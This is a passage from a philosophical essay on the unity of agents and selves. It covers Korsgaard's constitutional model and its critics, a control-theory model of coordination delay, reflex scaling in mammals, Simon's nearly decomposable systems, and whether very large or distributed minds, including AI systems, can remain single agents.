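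Korsgaard concludes that if the reason for being one agent is practical, individual human beings need not be the only agents. She accepts that there are "agents of different sizes in the world", from two people who join up for one task to corporations. In her view, people who share a territory urgently need to form a state, and the psychological functions that share a human body need even more urgently to form a person. She therefore calls the human body the basic kind of agent, but only as things stand.

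The qualification makes the link between bodies and agents depend on technology. Korsgaard discusses Thomas Nagel's story of a society that copies each person over thirty into new matter once a year, so that nobody ages. She would count the whole series of bodies as one person, since it could carry out plans and keep up friendships. In a note, she discusses a case from Bernard Williams in which many copies of a person exist at the same time. She would not count these copies as one person, because they would not necessarily lead a common life. Neither judgment depends on what the bodies are made of. Her reasoning also suggests that simultaneous copies who did lead a common life could be one agent.

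She takes the same practical approach to the unity of consciousness, which she considers an ability to coordinate conscious activities. She holds that being conscious is a feature of these activities rather than an inner light, and that the sense that they belong together amounts to perceiving no difficulty in coordinating them.

This is the least convincing part of the article. The two people carrying a sofa downstairs also coordinate how they look, listen and move, and may notice no difficulty in doing so. If the unity of consciousness were only coordination, they would share a little of it, but neither feels the other's aching arms. Korsgaard could reply that they integrate only a few activities, for a few minutes. That would explain why they have less unity than one person, but the ordinary view is that they have none. This objection need not undermine the argument about agency, because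 none of its premises concerns experience.

### Whether needing unity is having it

People can need something without having it, as a drowning man needs a boat. So even if a person needs to be unified in order to act, she may not be unified.

Anomaly makes a version of this objection to Korsgaard and to Simon Blackburn, who defends a similar view. People may be unable to deliberate without regarding themselves as unified, but this does not make them right. Someone might also be unable to deliberate without believing that her will is free, even if physics has fixed every choice she makes. Parfit knows that people ordinarily think of themselves as unified. He questions whether that belief is true, so pointing out that people can't help holding it does not answer him.

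Korsgaard defends her view with Kant's distinction between two standpoints. From the theoretical standpoint, people explain and predict what human beings do. From the practical standpoint, they decide what to do, and they have to see themselves as the originators of their actions. She regards both as legitimate and neither as more basic. Anomaly replies that practical thinking relies heavily on theoretical thinking. A New Yorker choosing between the A train and the Q train relies on beliefs about where the trains go, and her choice will not change their routes. Facts about what a person is might constrain her choices in the same way. Pomona College's *Korsgaard's Kantian view of personal identity* (1999), a set of course notes, raises a related worry that Korsgaard's practical conclusions presuppose theoretical ones.

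This objection weakens the second ground more than the first. The second ground describes how things seem to a person who is deliberating, and Nietzsche would say they seem that way because the winning drive has taken the name "I". Korsgaard herself concedes that the strongest desire may be what wins, which is compatible with his view. The first ground has better support because of the remark she borrows from Aristotle. People need to resolve their conflicts before they can act, and they act all day long. A woman who has picked up her coat and left the house has evidently settled whether to stay in. Her behaviour is the evidence that she is unified, and her need for unity explains why she is.

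However, the behaviour shows only that her parts produced one action on this occasion. That is less unity than Korsgaard wants, since she goes on to argue that a person should regard her whole life as the work of one agent. Anomaly objects to this step too, because friendships and projects can last for years without lasting a lifetime.

### One body or one agent first

Two people riding a tandem bicycle must coordinate, because they fall off if one steers left while the other leans right. Few people would conclude that the riders are one self. Sharing equipment creates a need for coordination, but it doesn't seem to change the number of agents.

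One possible difference between a body and a tandem is that a person moves her body directly. Kohler reports that Korsgaard holds that people raise their arms without doing anything else in order to raise them, whereas a cyclist moves the bicycle by moving her legs. But if "one body" means whatever one agent can move directly, the argument assumes the unity of the agent, which it was meant to explain.

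A defender could avoid the circularity by identifying the body biologically, as one living organism, without mentioning agency. But this leaves open whether each organism contains exactly one centre of control. Alternatively, Korsgaard could accept that the riders are one agent for as long as they ride, as she does for other people who coordinate on a task, and say that they differ from a person's motives in how much they share. Unlike the riders, who can get off, a person's motives cannot move to another body, and nearly everything they could ever achieve depends on the one they share. This reply doesn't assume an agent at the start, but it makes being one agent a matter of degree.

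*Self-Constitution* addresses who does the unifying. In the section *Kant and the Constitutional Model*, Korsgaard argues that reason and desire have different roles, rejecting the idea that they are rival forces and that the person is whichever of them wins. Inclination proposes something, such as doing a certain act for a pleasant end, and reason decides by considering whether the person could make a law of acting in that way for that end. The decision belongs to the person because she identifies with the whole arrangement, in which reason rules, and not with reason alone, which would make her a despot over the rest of herself.

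On this account, an agent begins to exist only when it is unified. Garnett suggests that the thing to be unified is a "proto-agent", a heap of incentives that becomes an agent by coming under a constitution. It remains unclear how a heap could adopt a constitution. The same difficulty arises in Korsgaard's discussion of real states. She imagines a hundred people who want to form a state, ninety-eight of whom prefer democracy while two prefer to be ruled by a man called Solomon. They can't settle this by majority vote, because they disagree about whether the majority should rule.

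Korsgaard gets past the impasse by supposing that the people are already ruled somehow, perhaps illegitimately, and that a constitution later replaces any particular ruler. A person could start in the same way, although Korsgaard is writing about political legitimacy here and the comparison is a reconstruction. Instinct and upbringing would give a child a rough way of settling conflicts before she could choose one, and she could revise it later. Some coordination would then come before reflection and make it possible.

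### How much unity an agent needs

In her later book, Korsgaard requires more unity than she did in her 1989 argument. She argues that someone who identified with each impulse in turn, and with no general principle, would be a "mere heap" and not an agent. Garnett answers with a case from Harry Frankfurt. A mother concludes that she ought to give up her child for adoption but cannot sign the papers when the time comes. She has not changed her mind about the reasons. She wants to keep this child and is not endorsing any rule for other mothers or for other children she might have, yet it would be strange to say that nobody acted when she put down the pen.

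Korsgaard also gives an example of a poorly unified person, a student called Jeremy, whose impulses each ruin the one before. He sits down to revise for an exam, feels restless and goes for a walk. He goes into a bookshop because a title attracts him, but before he finds the book a friend invites him for a beer. The noise in the bar gives him a headache, so he goes home before the beer arrives, in too much pain to study.

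His evening resembles the first gazelle's trips between grass and water. But Garnett points out that Jeremy never breaks his own principle, which is to do whatever he most wants at the time. A person with much better principles could have the same evening. If the book were a rare edition that Jeremy's father had long wanted, and the friend were someone Jeremy was in love with, each change of plan could be well reasoned, and he would still come home with nothing done. Garnett concludes that Korsgaard conflates two kinds of unity, one that comes from having any decision procedure at all, and a more demanding one that some procedures provide better than others.

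The gazelle example suggests that the fault in Korsgaard's original version lies in the timing of Jeremy's choices. He abandons each activity as soon as another looks slightly better. If he had favoured whatever he was already doing by some margin, he would have stayed at his desk or at least got the book. Reflection might correct this fault, but a habit would also correct it.

If agents must be unified, badly unified action seems impossible, because anything that falls short of unity would not be action. Korsgaard replies that an agent can be defective and still be an agent, just as a house with a leaking roof is still a house. Garnett doubts that unity is part of being an agent in the way that keeping out the weather is part of being a house. Agents may simply be unified or disunified, as they may be agile or clumsy. Pauer-Studer (2017), in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility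 of Bad Action*, tries to save the approach by distinguishing rules that make an activity what it is from rules that regulate it. She applies this distinction to Kant's categorical imperative, the demand to act only on principles that one could will as universal laws, to argue that someone can break it and still act autonomously.

Elijah Millgram goes further and denies that disunity is always a defect. In *Segmented Agency*, Millgram (2013) argues that human beings survive by specialising in one niche, often a social role, and then abandoning it for another when the world changes. He mainly criticises Michael Bratman, who explains self-government through long-lasting policies about what to treat as a reason, but Millgram also counts Korsgaard among those who share Bratman's general view.

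Millgram's central example is a Jewish philosophy professor in Germany in the 1930s. The professor's policies are to take his old supervisor's advice, to ignore outlandish rumours and to keep politics out of career decisions. They served him well in a university. Now the supervisor tells him that things will improve, and the rumours are about what happens to Jews who have been taken away. None of his policies tells him to drop the others. If he drops them anyway and leaves the country, Millgram thinks he has governed himself as well as anyone could. But a theory that traces his real decisions to his policies, or to his "constitution", cannot count this decision as fully his.

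Lumsden and Ulatowski report in *One Self per Customer?* that Bratman answers that a self-governing person would normally fall back on general policies for handling sudden change. Millgram considers one such policy, "stop, look and listen", and replies that it suits only some emergencies. Korsgaard's own reply, in *Self-Constitution*, is to treat principles as provisional and expect unforeseen cases. This accounts better for someone who discovers an exception to a principle than for someone who discovers that he was wrong about what would count as a good reason to revise it.

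Even so, the professor who flees acts as a single agent when he packs one suitcase and boards one train. Millgram's case therefore counts against the idea that a person needs one lasting principle, but it does not challenge the first ground. His later book *Why didn't Nietzsche get his act together?* (2023) discusses a more extreme case, Nietzsche, who produced his work while losing his unity as an agent.

 

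Lumsden and Ulatowski find disunity within a single week of ordinary life. A lecturer faced with an exasperated student draws on years of teaching and stays tactful. At dinner with her partner that evening, she draws on a different history, with different feelings and expectations. They call each of these a narrative thread, and they deny that one overarching story has to join them. But they also describe how the threads are connected well enough for coherent action. People usually switch between threads smoothly and without noticing, each thread tends to include some acknowledgment of the others, some situations call for a temporary blend, and some plans involve several threads. Their account thus gives up the single story but keeps the coordination that the first ground requires.

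Millgram also accuses Bratman of assuming that whatever holds a person together also expresses what she stands for. Police forces hold states together, but what the police endorse is not thereby the view of the state. Similarly, the mechanism that coordinates a person's motives might hold her together without expressing what she stands for. Korsgaard's constitution is meant to do both jobs, by settling conflicts and by determining whose decision counts. A threshold in the brain could settle conflicts without doing the second job. So someone can accept Korsgaard's argument about the number of agents and remain unsure which of a person's motives are truly her own.

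### How long a person has to decide

Korsgaard says that the parts in conflict must "somehow" reach a decision, but she does not say how soon. Her argument nevertheless depends on the need to act, and actions have deadlines.

An agent has to resolve a conflict before delay decides the outcome. A tilting cup allows much less time for this than a filling reservoir. A fifteen-year-old girl torn between medicine and music can stay undecided for three years without being any less one agent, provided that nothing she does in the meantime depends on the choice. Once her application forms are due, she has to choose. The need to act therefore sets a time limit for each action, but no single limit for agents in general. Many conflicts never have to be resolved, because a person never has to act on most of what she wants.

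Doing nothing meets the deadline only if someone chooses to do nothing. In *Self-Constitution*, Korsgaard says that choosing not to act makes not acting a kind of action. The engineers could not reach one another, so they did not choose, as a committee, to leave the gates to chance.

Deliberation can go on indefinitely, because a person can ask whether to endorse any principle, and then ask the same about the principle she used to answer. Garnett observes that most people avoid deliberating endlessly like Hamlet by stopping when circumstances become pressing enough, and acting on whatever they identify with at that point. A surgeon who finds unexpected bleeding may have a minute to deliberate, while a voter may have several months.

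## Coordination speed as the criterion

Deadlines vary so much between actions that "fast enough" in the speed criterion cannot mean a fixed number of seconds. Control theory, the mathematics of systems that correct their own errors, can make the phrase exact. The model below illustrates this with standard control theory, but no defender of the speed criterion has proposed the model as a definition.

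### Drift, correction and delay

Suppose two parts have to keep to the same heading, price or plan. Call the gap between them *d*. Left alone, the parts drift apart at a steady rate *v*. A link between them works against the gap with strength *k*, but news of the gap takes a time *T* to arrive and have an effect. The correction at any moment therefore answers to the gap as it stood *T* earlier, and the gap changes at the rate

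> *d*′(*t*) = *v* − *k* × *d*(*t* − *T*)

If *k* is 2 per second, for instance, a gap of one centimetre produces a correction of two centimetres a second.

The gap stops changing when the correction equals the drift, which happens at *d* = *v*/*k*. It can't settle at zero, because without a gap there would be no correction and the drift would open it again. Increasing *k* strengthens the correction and makes the settled gap smaller, but the delay limits how small it can get. A strong correction that arrives late keeps pushing after the gap has closed and drives the parts past each other.

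At the limit, the gap swings around its settled value in regular waves that neither grow nor shrink. If the swing is cos(ω*t*), its rate of change, −ω sin(ω*t*), must equal −*k* cos(ω*t* − ω*T*) at every moment. This requires ω*T* = π/2 and *k* = ω, so the correction arrives a quarter of a wave late and *kT* equals π/2, or about 1.57. The gap settles if *kT* is below π/2, and the swings grow if it is above. This result is standard, and control theorists have studied the same problem in whole networks. *Consensus problems in networks of agents with switching topology and time-delays* (Olfati-Saber and Murray) analyses when agents with delayed links converge. *Average consensus problems in networks of agents with delayed communications* (Bliman and Ferrari-Trecate, 2005) allows the delays to vary over time and from link to link.

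Since *k* has to stay below π/(2*T*), the settled gap *v*/*k* always exceeds 2*vT*/π, or about 0.64*vT*, where *vT* is the distance the parts drift during one delay. Strengthening the link can't bring them closer than this. For the parts to settle without swinging, *kT* can be at most about 0.37, which makes the gap at least about 2.7*vT*.

With a delay of 25 milliseconds, about that of the spinal response in the arm, and a drift of 10 centimetres a second, the smallest possible gap is 1.6 millimetres. With the same drift and a delay of one year, as for two stations a light year apart, the gap would be at least 2,000 kilometres. But if the stations drift apart by only 2.5 millimetres a year, the smallest possible gap is 1.6 millimetres again. A link more than a billion times slower can therefore hold parts just as close together, provided that their drift is slower by the same factor.

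The goal also matters, because some goals tolerate larger errors than others. If *E* is the largest gap that the shared goal can survive, the longest delay *T* that keeps the parts within it is about 1.6 times *E*/*v*, where *E*/*v* is the time an uncorrected gap takes to spoil the goal. To avoid swinging, the parts need a delay of at most a little more than a third of that time. Suppose the engineers' conflicting orders would have ruined the reservoir in four hours. A link with a one-hour delay would have been fast enough, but a meeting nine hours later was too late.

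Anders Sandberg reaches a similar conclusion about control in general in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*. He compares a slow controller to someone steering a boat who reacts too late and sways from side to side. He points out that nothing changes if the controller and what it tracks speed up equally.

The equation leaves a lot out. It represents a goal as a single number and assumes that neither part has a more recent measurement of the gap than the other. A part that could compare its own current state with delayed information about its partner might safely make stronger corrections. But the model shows that the speed criterion requires the delay, the drift and the tolerable error, so we cannot judge from latency alone whether parts form one self.

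### Reflexes from shrews to elephants

Land mammals are a natural test because they vary a millionfold in weight and nobody doubts that each is one animal. More and Donelan (2018), in *Scaling of sensorimotor delays in terrestrial mammals*, estimated the delay of the fastest reflex in the leg. When the calf muscle is stretched, a signal runs along a nerve to the spinal cord, crosses a single junction between nerve cells and runs back to make the muscle contract. More and Donelan combined their earlier measurements with published ones to estimate six components of this delay, from the stretch to the muscle's peak force. The total is about 31 milliseconds multiplied by the animal's weight in kilograms to the power 0.21, which is about 10 milliseconds for a 5-gram shrew and about 180 for a 5-tonne elephant.

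Large animals have slower reflexes than small ones, but they also move more slowly, which makes up for most of the difference. An elephant's reflex takes 17 times as long as a shrew's, so if absolute speed made a self, the elephant would be much less of one. But at the speed where each animal changes from a trot to a gallop, the reflex takes about 60 per cent of the time that the elephant's foot spends on the ground and about 25 per cent for the shrew, which is slightly more than a twofold difference. Elephants reduce the difference further by never running as fast as their size would suggest. More and Donelan conclude that a trotting elephant has similar relative delays to a galloping shrew.

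About 70 per cent of the delay occurs inside the muscle, which needs time to build up force, rather than in the signal's travel. Even if an elephant's nerves carried signals instantly, its reflex would still take about 120 milliseconds. The leg then has to move, and according to *Scaling of inertial delays in terrestrial mammals*, the time needed to overcome a limb's inertia rises even more steeply with body weight than the reflex delay does. A speed criterion based only on the links between parts would leave out much of what slows a large animal down.

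The criterion is harder to apply to sprinting. In an animal of about 200 kilograms, such as a large deer, the reflex at full speed takes almost as long as the foot stays on the ground. If the deer steps into a hole, that leg can't correct the error before it lifts off again, but the other legs can compensate because a whole stride lasts about four times as long as the reflex. Whether the deer is fast enough therefore depends on the task, since it is too slow to steady one foot but usually fast enough to stay upright and get away.

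Saying that the deer stops being one self for a fraction of every stride would be absurd, so a defender of the speed criterion should apply it to the goals of the whole animal, such as escaping. That choice is reasonable, but we can't make it from the measurements alone, because we have to know which goals belong to the whole before we can ask whether its parts are fast enough to pursue them.

### Prediction in place of speed

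An animal can sometimes do without quick corrections by planning ahead. Mohamed Thangal, More and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of sensorimotor delays and muscle force capacity limits on the performance*, simulated mammals of different sizes swinging a leg forward 30 degrees after tripping. In one version, the controller keeps correcting the leg using delayed information. In the other, it plans the whole movement in advance, pushing as hard as possible and then braking as hard as possible from a precalculated moment.

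At top speed, a 1-kilogram animal has about 148 milliseconds in which to move the leg. With a delay of 31 milliseconds, the continuously corrected swing takes 199 milliseconds and the planned one takes 62, so only the planned swing is fast enough. The same is true at every body size they simulated. Stronger muscles would not make the corrected swing fast enough, because it already uses only a fraction of the available force. With such old information, a stronger correction would make the leg overshoot. The same limit applies to *k* in the simple model.

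These are simulations of pendulums with muscles, and real legs have many more joints and pathways. But Mohamed Thangal and colleagues also describe an experiment on living stick insects in which researchers lengthened the delay in a leg joint's reflexes. As the delay grew, the leg began to tremble, as we would expect from the equation.

We can add prediction to the simple model. Suppose the parts expect a drift of *u* and compensate for it in advance. The link then has to correct only the remainder, *v* − *u*, so the smallest possible gap falls to 2(*v* − *u*)*T*/π. For example, suppose a current pulls two ships apart at 2 kilometres an hour, and their corrections always rely on positions an hour old. At best, they can hold formation to within about 1.3 kilometres. If a chart lets them allow for 1.8 kilometres an hour of the drift, the limit drops to about 130 metres. A radio link with a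 six-minute delay would give the same limit without a chart.

The chart represents the world, and using it takes a modest amount of cognition, so cognition can substitute for speed. People seem to make the same substitution when they stand. Mohamed Thangal and colleagues cite experiments in which people balanced in a robotic simulator that delayed what they sensed. The body's own delay in standing is between 100 and 160 milliseconds, and with training, people learned to cope with an additional 400 milliseconds.

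One explanation is that the nervous system uses a model of the body to estimate where the body is now from information about where it was. One controller of this type, the Smith predictor, simulates the result of its commands and acts on that result before the real one is known. Some researchers have suggested that the cerebellum works like this. If they are right, the patients whom Rosenblueth and colleagues described may overshoot because they lack this prediction and make full-strength corrections based on outdated information.

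Prediction doesn't have to involve thought, however. When a cockroach is suddenly pushed from the side, its springy legs and muscles push against the ground sooner than any nerve signal could make them. Evolution has fitted the legs to the disturbances cockroaches usually meet, without giving them a model of anything. So a defender of the capacity criterion can't conclude that anything that copes with delay must be able to reason.

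Prediction also has a limit that neither a better model nor a better body can remove, because some drift is random. A part can't allow for a random change in its partner until information about the change arrives. If the difference between the two parts changes in random steps, the unavoidable error grows with the square root of the delay, so quadrupling the delay doubles the error. Parts that learn are especially hard to predict, since working out exactly what another part will conclude can require doing all of its learning too.

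### Simon's rooms and cubicles

So far, we have taken the two parts as given. The speed criterion is also supposed to help decide which parts belong together, and that requires comparing many links at once. Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) provides a way to do this. Simon calls a system *nearly decomposable* if its parts interact strongly within subsystems and weakly, though not negligibly, between them.

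His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. It contains rooms with well-insulated walls, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ from each other. After several days, the whole building is at one temperature.

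In a numerical version of the example, two rooms have two cubicles each, and one cubicle in each room touches the wall between the rooms. Within a room, heat flows at a rate of 1 per hour, so a cubicle one degree warmer than its neighbour cools at one degree an hour. The neighbour warms at the same rate, so the difference between them shrinks at a rate of 2 per hour and falls to 37 per cent of its starting value in half an hour. Through the wall, the rate is only 0.01 per hour. Each cubicle at the wall shares the heat it gains or loses with the other cubicle in its room, so the difference between the two rooms' average temperatures also shrinks at about 0.01 per hour and takes 100 hours to fall to 37 per cent. The table lists temperatures to the nearest degree, starting with the cubicle at the wall.

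| Hours | First room | Second room |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24, 16 | 14, 6 |
| ½ | 21, 19 | 12, 9 |
| 3 | 20, 20 | 10, 10 |
| 100 | 17, 17 | 13, 13 |
| 500 | 15, 15 | 15, 15 |

Simon concludes that each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends on them only "in an aggregate way" in the long run. After three hours, one thermometer per room, rather than one per cubicle, is enough to predict how the building's temperature will change. So the parts of a large system may need very little bandwidth between them, as long as each part needs only a summary of the others.

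Coordination is about 200 times faster on either side of the wall than across it, but that doesn't make the wall the boundary of a self, because the parts of a room can reach the same temperature without sharing a goal. If someone lights a candle in one cubicle, the heat spreads until both cubicles are warmer, and nothing brings the room back to 20 degrees.

Suppose each room now has a heater and a thermostat, one set to 19 degrees and the other to 21, so that each has a target and corrects departures from it. The walls are the same as before, but the slow exchange of heat between the rooms now separates two control loops that work slightly against each other. A gap in rates can show where one agent ends and another begins, but only if there are agents there.

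Even among agents, the gaps don't pick out a unique boundary, because complex systems tend to have gaps at several levels. Simon finds them among the forces that hold atoms together in molecules, and again among the weaker forces between molecules. In a company, people deal more with colleagues in their own department than with those in others. What counts as a subsystem depends on how weak an interaction has to be before we ignore it. If we ignore the interactions between departments, each department is a separate unit, but if we count them, the unit is the whole company.

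Simon explains why such levels are common without referring to selves. Two watchmakers build watches of 1,000 parts each, and phone calls from customers keep interrupting them. One watchmaker's unfinished watch falls apart completely whenever he puts it down. The other builds stable units of about ten parts, joins ten of these into larger units, and joins ten of those into a watch. If each man has a one-in-a-hundred chance of being interrupted while adding a part, the first takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. Simon argues that evolution favours systems made of stable subassemblies for the same reason. A watch built this way is nearly decomposable, but its subassemblies are not selves, and neither are the cubicles.

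Grouping parts by how fast they interact can even put the boundaries in the wrong place. Two pianists playing a duet respond to each other within a fraction of a second, while each player's immune system may take days to respond to an infection. By speed alone, we would group the four hands together before we grouped a pianist's hands with her own immune system. Yet her hands and her immune system both help to keep the same person alive, while the pianists coordinate only for the ten minutes the duet lasts. In the delay model, the slow link is good enough because an infection usually develops over days, so a response that takes days can still be in time.

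A defender of the speed criterion can therefore use Simon's method, but must count only the interactions that correct departures from a shared goal and judge each by how quickly that goal can go wrong.

### Minds as large as planets and galaxies

No signal travels faster than light, so a large enough mind must have long internal delays, whatever it is made of. In *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, Sandberg (1999) divides a system's internal delay by the time its basic elements take to change state. He estimates this ratio at about 1 for a human brain and about 3 for the Internet. When the ratio is high, an element can change state many times before a signal reaches it from the far side of the system.

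He applies this measure to three imaginary computers. *Zeus* is a solid ball of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 kilometres, somewhat larger than the Earth. Light takes 0.03 seconds to travel from its centre to its surface, and its elements switch in about a trillionth of a second, so its ratio is about 40 billion. *Uranos* is a swarm of machines around a star, with an average delay of 660 seconds between distant parts and a ratio thousands of times higher. *Chronos* is a ball of extremely dense matter 100 kilometres in size. It is the smallest of the three, but its elements work so fast that it has the highest ratio and is the most spread out relative to its processing speed.

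Whether Zeus is one self depends on what it is trying to do. If it is talking with a human, a delay of a few hundredths of a second hardly matters. If its goal required all its elements to agree at every step, no part more than about a third of a millimetre across could keep up. Sandberg calculates that a mind running at human speed could span at most 30,000 kilometres before delays began to slow it down, since light covers that distance in a tenth of a second. The same reasoning would limit a mind that thinks a thousand times faster to 30 kilometres.

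Sandberg suggests that organizing a mind in layers could allow it to be much larger. In humans, fast low-level systems handle most perception and movement, while slower high-level ones step in when necessary. People tend to credit their conscious minds with things that the lower levels did a few hundred milliseconds earlier. A giant mind with more layers might likewise stay unified at its top level, even if that level worked very slowly.

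This is a conjecture, but Simon's second conclusion supports part of it, because a slow top level could manage with summaries from the levels below. This arrangement would work only if whatever the top level has to keep aligned changes slowly. A planet-sized mind could coordinate its long-term plans this way, but not its split-second reactions. Sandberg also says the higher levels would experience themselves as acting in real time, but a mind that had lost control of its lower levels might have the same impression.

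The astronomer Gregory Laughlin is more pessimistic about size. In *Can a Living Creature Be as Big as a Galaxy?*, published in Nautilus, he estimates that a signal crosses a human brain in about a millisecond, which allows about 2 trillion crossings in a lifetime. In a brain as large as the solar system, he writes, the same number of crossings would take longer than the universe has existed, even if signals travelled at the speed of light.

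Laughlin's claim is correct if the solar system includes the distant comets and wrong if it stops at the planets. Dividing the age of the universe, 13.8 billion years, by 2 trillion gives about 60 hours per crossing. In that time light travels about 436 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, so the brain would need a diameter larger than that for the claim to hold. The orbit of Neptune is only about 60 times the Earth-Sun distance across. Light crosses it in a little over eight hours, so 2 trillion crossings would take 1.9 billion years.

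His figure for the galaxy also needs correcting. He says only about 10,000 messages have had time to cross it since it formed. But the galaxy is roughly 100,000 light years across and about 13 billion years old, which leaves time for about 130,000 crossings. The corrected figure still gives little support to the idea of a galactic mind, because a human brain, at a millisecond per crossing, makes that many in just over two minutes.

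Laughlin infers that minds much larger than a star would not yet have had time to do anything. His argument concerns cognitive capacity, or how much thinking the whole could have done, and leaves open whether the whole would be one agent or many. A galaxy-wide system whose parts diverged only slightly in a million years could remain coordinated on a common project, even though it had hardly begun to think. A system could also exchange signals billions of times and still lose coordination because its parts changed too quickly.

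### Whether delay turns one machine into several agents

The novelist Peter Watts has connected latency with the unity of brains, and some writers think that a widely distributed artificial intelligence would inevitably break up. The 2021 essay *An argument for expecting distributed, multi-agent AI systems* argues that a highly intelligent system must keep learning once it is in use, because the world keeps changing. Some of what it has to learn is available only locally. Moving data takes time and energy, so the system will process some of the data near where it collects it, and at any moment its parts will have different information. The essay concludes that the parts will develop separate "individuality", and that it will be more useful to treat the system as many agents.

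The writer later described this as a sketch with holes that does not establish the conclusion by itself. The weakest step is the last one, from different information to different agents. The parts of any system with internal delays have different information at every moment. A person's hand touches a hot pan before her brain registers it, but she doesn't become two agents in the meantime. Under the delay model, what matters is how far the parts' goals can diverge before news of the divergence arrives. If the parts learn different facts but their goals stay fixed, that divergence may be zero, even with a delay of a thousand years.

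The argument could be repaired by adding the premise that learning changes goals as well as beliefs. The essay comes close to this premise in suggesting that people underestimate how quickly different information leads to different purposes. This is plausible for systems that revise their aims from experience, but it would depend on how the machine was designed and doesn't follow from physics. The essay partly accepts the objection that a system good at reorganising itself could stay tightly coupled across a distance.

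Koichi Takahashi argues in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) that the arrangement of an agent's sensors and actuators determines where it ends and others begin. If the agent's main computing elements are far apart, the speed of light limits how quickly it can respond as a whole. It could get around this limit by placing copies of itself in distant locations and communicating with them based on predictions, so that each copy could respond to local events immediately.

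But the copies have to keep their information consistent, and Takahashi cites two theorems about computer networks that show how this can slow them down. According to the first, when a fault cuts some copies off from the others, they must either stop answering requests or risk answering from outdated records. According to the second, a single failed process can prevent the rest from reaching agreement within any guaranteed time. He adds that in practice a system can often overcome these problems if it can wait. He concludes that a distributed system has a maximum guaranteed speed of response, and that adding more copies can't raise it indefinitely. This is a much weaker claim than that the copies must become separate agents.

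Fixed goals also cause trouble for the speed criterion. Suppose two probes leave the Earth in opposite directions to map different halves of the sky for a single atlas. They follow a plan made before launch and never exchange a signal, yet they keep pursuing a shared goal. If the criterion requires continuing coordination, the probes are two agents, however well their work fits together. If it requires only that the parts' goals never diverge too far, the probes count as one agent, and so might any group of strangers with a good enough plan. The first reading is closer to the idea that speed matters, but its defender has to explain why exchanging signals is important when the probes have nothing to correct.

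The 2021 essay gives its own example of separation, in which a machine sends part of itself to a distant corner of the universe and both halves go on learning. When the traveller returns, each half has reason to wonder whether the other has turned against it, so neither immediately shares information that could be used to attack it, though they may still share harmless information, such as what the weather is like. The essay takes this to show that individuality comes in degrees, but the delay model suggests that it may also vary from goal to goal. The two halves might still be fast enough to act as one agent for a goal that changes slowly and tolerates large errors. They would already be two agents where security is concerned, because a single undetected change of mind could be fatal.

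## Cognitive capacity as the criterion

The speed criterion needs an account of which goals the parts share, and the delay model doesn't supply one. Philosophers who start from cognition seem better able to give one, because a creature that can think about itself can also think about which goals are its own. Most of them were defining a *person*, though, so reading their definitions as versions of the capacity criterion is an interpretation.

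### From self-consciousness to rational unity

John Locke proposes self-consciousness as the criterion. Besides reason and reflection, he requires that a person "can consider it self as it self", the same thinking thing in different times and places. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Personal Identity*, he added the chapter on persons and their persistence to his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694. He holds that a person extends back in time as far as her consciousness of past thoughts and actions does.

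Locke imagines one body with two consciousnesses, one active by day and the other by night, with no memory or awareness passing between them. He thinks the day-man and the night-man would be as distinct as Socrates and Plato, despite sharing a body. Each can consider himself as himself, so they are two persons because their thoughts aren't linked, not because their capacities differ. Even for Locke, then, the capacity for reflection makes each of them a person, but the links between thoughts determine how many persons there are.

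Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that persons differ from other creatures in the structure of their will. Many animals have desires, but he thinks only human beings also want to have, or be rid of, some of their desires. Someone who wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act has what he calls a second-order volition. He calls a creature with no second-order volitions a *wanton*.

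Frankfurt compares two drug addicts who each crave the drug and also want to stay off it. The unwilling addict wants to act on his desire to stay off the drug, and feels defeated when he gives in to the craving. The wanton addict doesn't care which desire he acts on. Frankfurt denies that the wanton is a person, but allows that a wanton can reason about how to get what he wants. The wanton is also still one agent, who either takes the drug or doesn't. Second-order volitions help explain why the unwilling addict might say that the craving isn't really his, but they don't seem to explain why he is one agent, especially since they can conflict too. Frankfurt thinks that if they conflict badly enough, the person can no longer side with any of his desires, and this destroys him as a person.

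Daniel Dennett's *Conditions of Personhood* (1976) sets out six conditions that a person must meet, building up to self-consciousness. The first three are being rational, having states such as beliefs and desires, and being something towards which others take a certain attitude. Dennett thinks these three depend on one another. If we can predict what a thing will do by treating it as a rational believer with desires, it is an *intentional system*. Even a chess computer qualifies, and so, just barely, does a potted ivy that "wants" to reach the light. The other three conditions each depend on the ones before. A person must be able to take the same attitude towards others, communicate in words, and be conscious in some special way, such as being self-conscious.

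Peter Ashley wrote to Dennett about a dog who wanted the armchair he was sitting in. She whimpered without success, then went to the front door and scratched at it. When Ashley got up to let her out, she ran back and took the chair. If she meant him to believe that she wanted to go out, she had intentions about his beliefs and so met the fourth condition. Dennett prefers a simpler explanation, that she had learned that scratching brings Ashley to the door, but she was one dog on either explanation.

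The intentional stance is even less help with counting. It can work for an ant carrying a leaf and for its colony, so we can't use its success to decide whether to count the ants, the colony or both.

Carol Rovane (1997) intends her criterion as a way to count persons. In *The Bounds of Agency*, a commitment to achieving overall rational unity within a single point of view makes someone a person. Someone with this commitment tries to remove contradictions among her beliefs, rank her preferences and act on a judgment that takes everything into account. *Rationality and persons* (Rovane 2004) treats achieving this unity as the one overarching requirement that rationality places on persons.

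Neither a body nor a stream of consciousness sets the limits of such a point of view. Suppose two sisters run a bakery and commit themselves to deliberating about it as one, with one set of beliefs about suppliers and one ranking of spending priorities. If they did this thoroughly enough, Rovane would say that one person with two bodies ran the bakery. Conversely, one human being contains several persons if parts of her commit themselves to separate projects and each part keeps its own beliefs and preferences consistent. Rovane (2006), in *Why do individuals matter?*, compares this second possibility to Jekyll and Hyde. She grants that pure cases may never have occurred, but thinks people achieve the first kind of unity to some degree whenever they work together.

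### Ismael's ship and Dennett's termites

Dennett later gave a much less demanding account of selves in *The Origins of Selves* (1989), which begins with the lobster, an animal that doesn't eat itself when hungry. On this account, any organisation that tends to control and preserve one portion of the world has a minimal self. His slogan for the self's boundary is "You are what you control and care for", and the boundary includes a hermit crab's borrowed shell.

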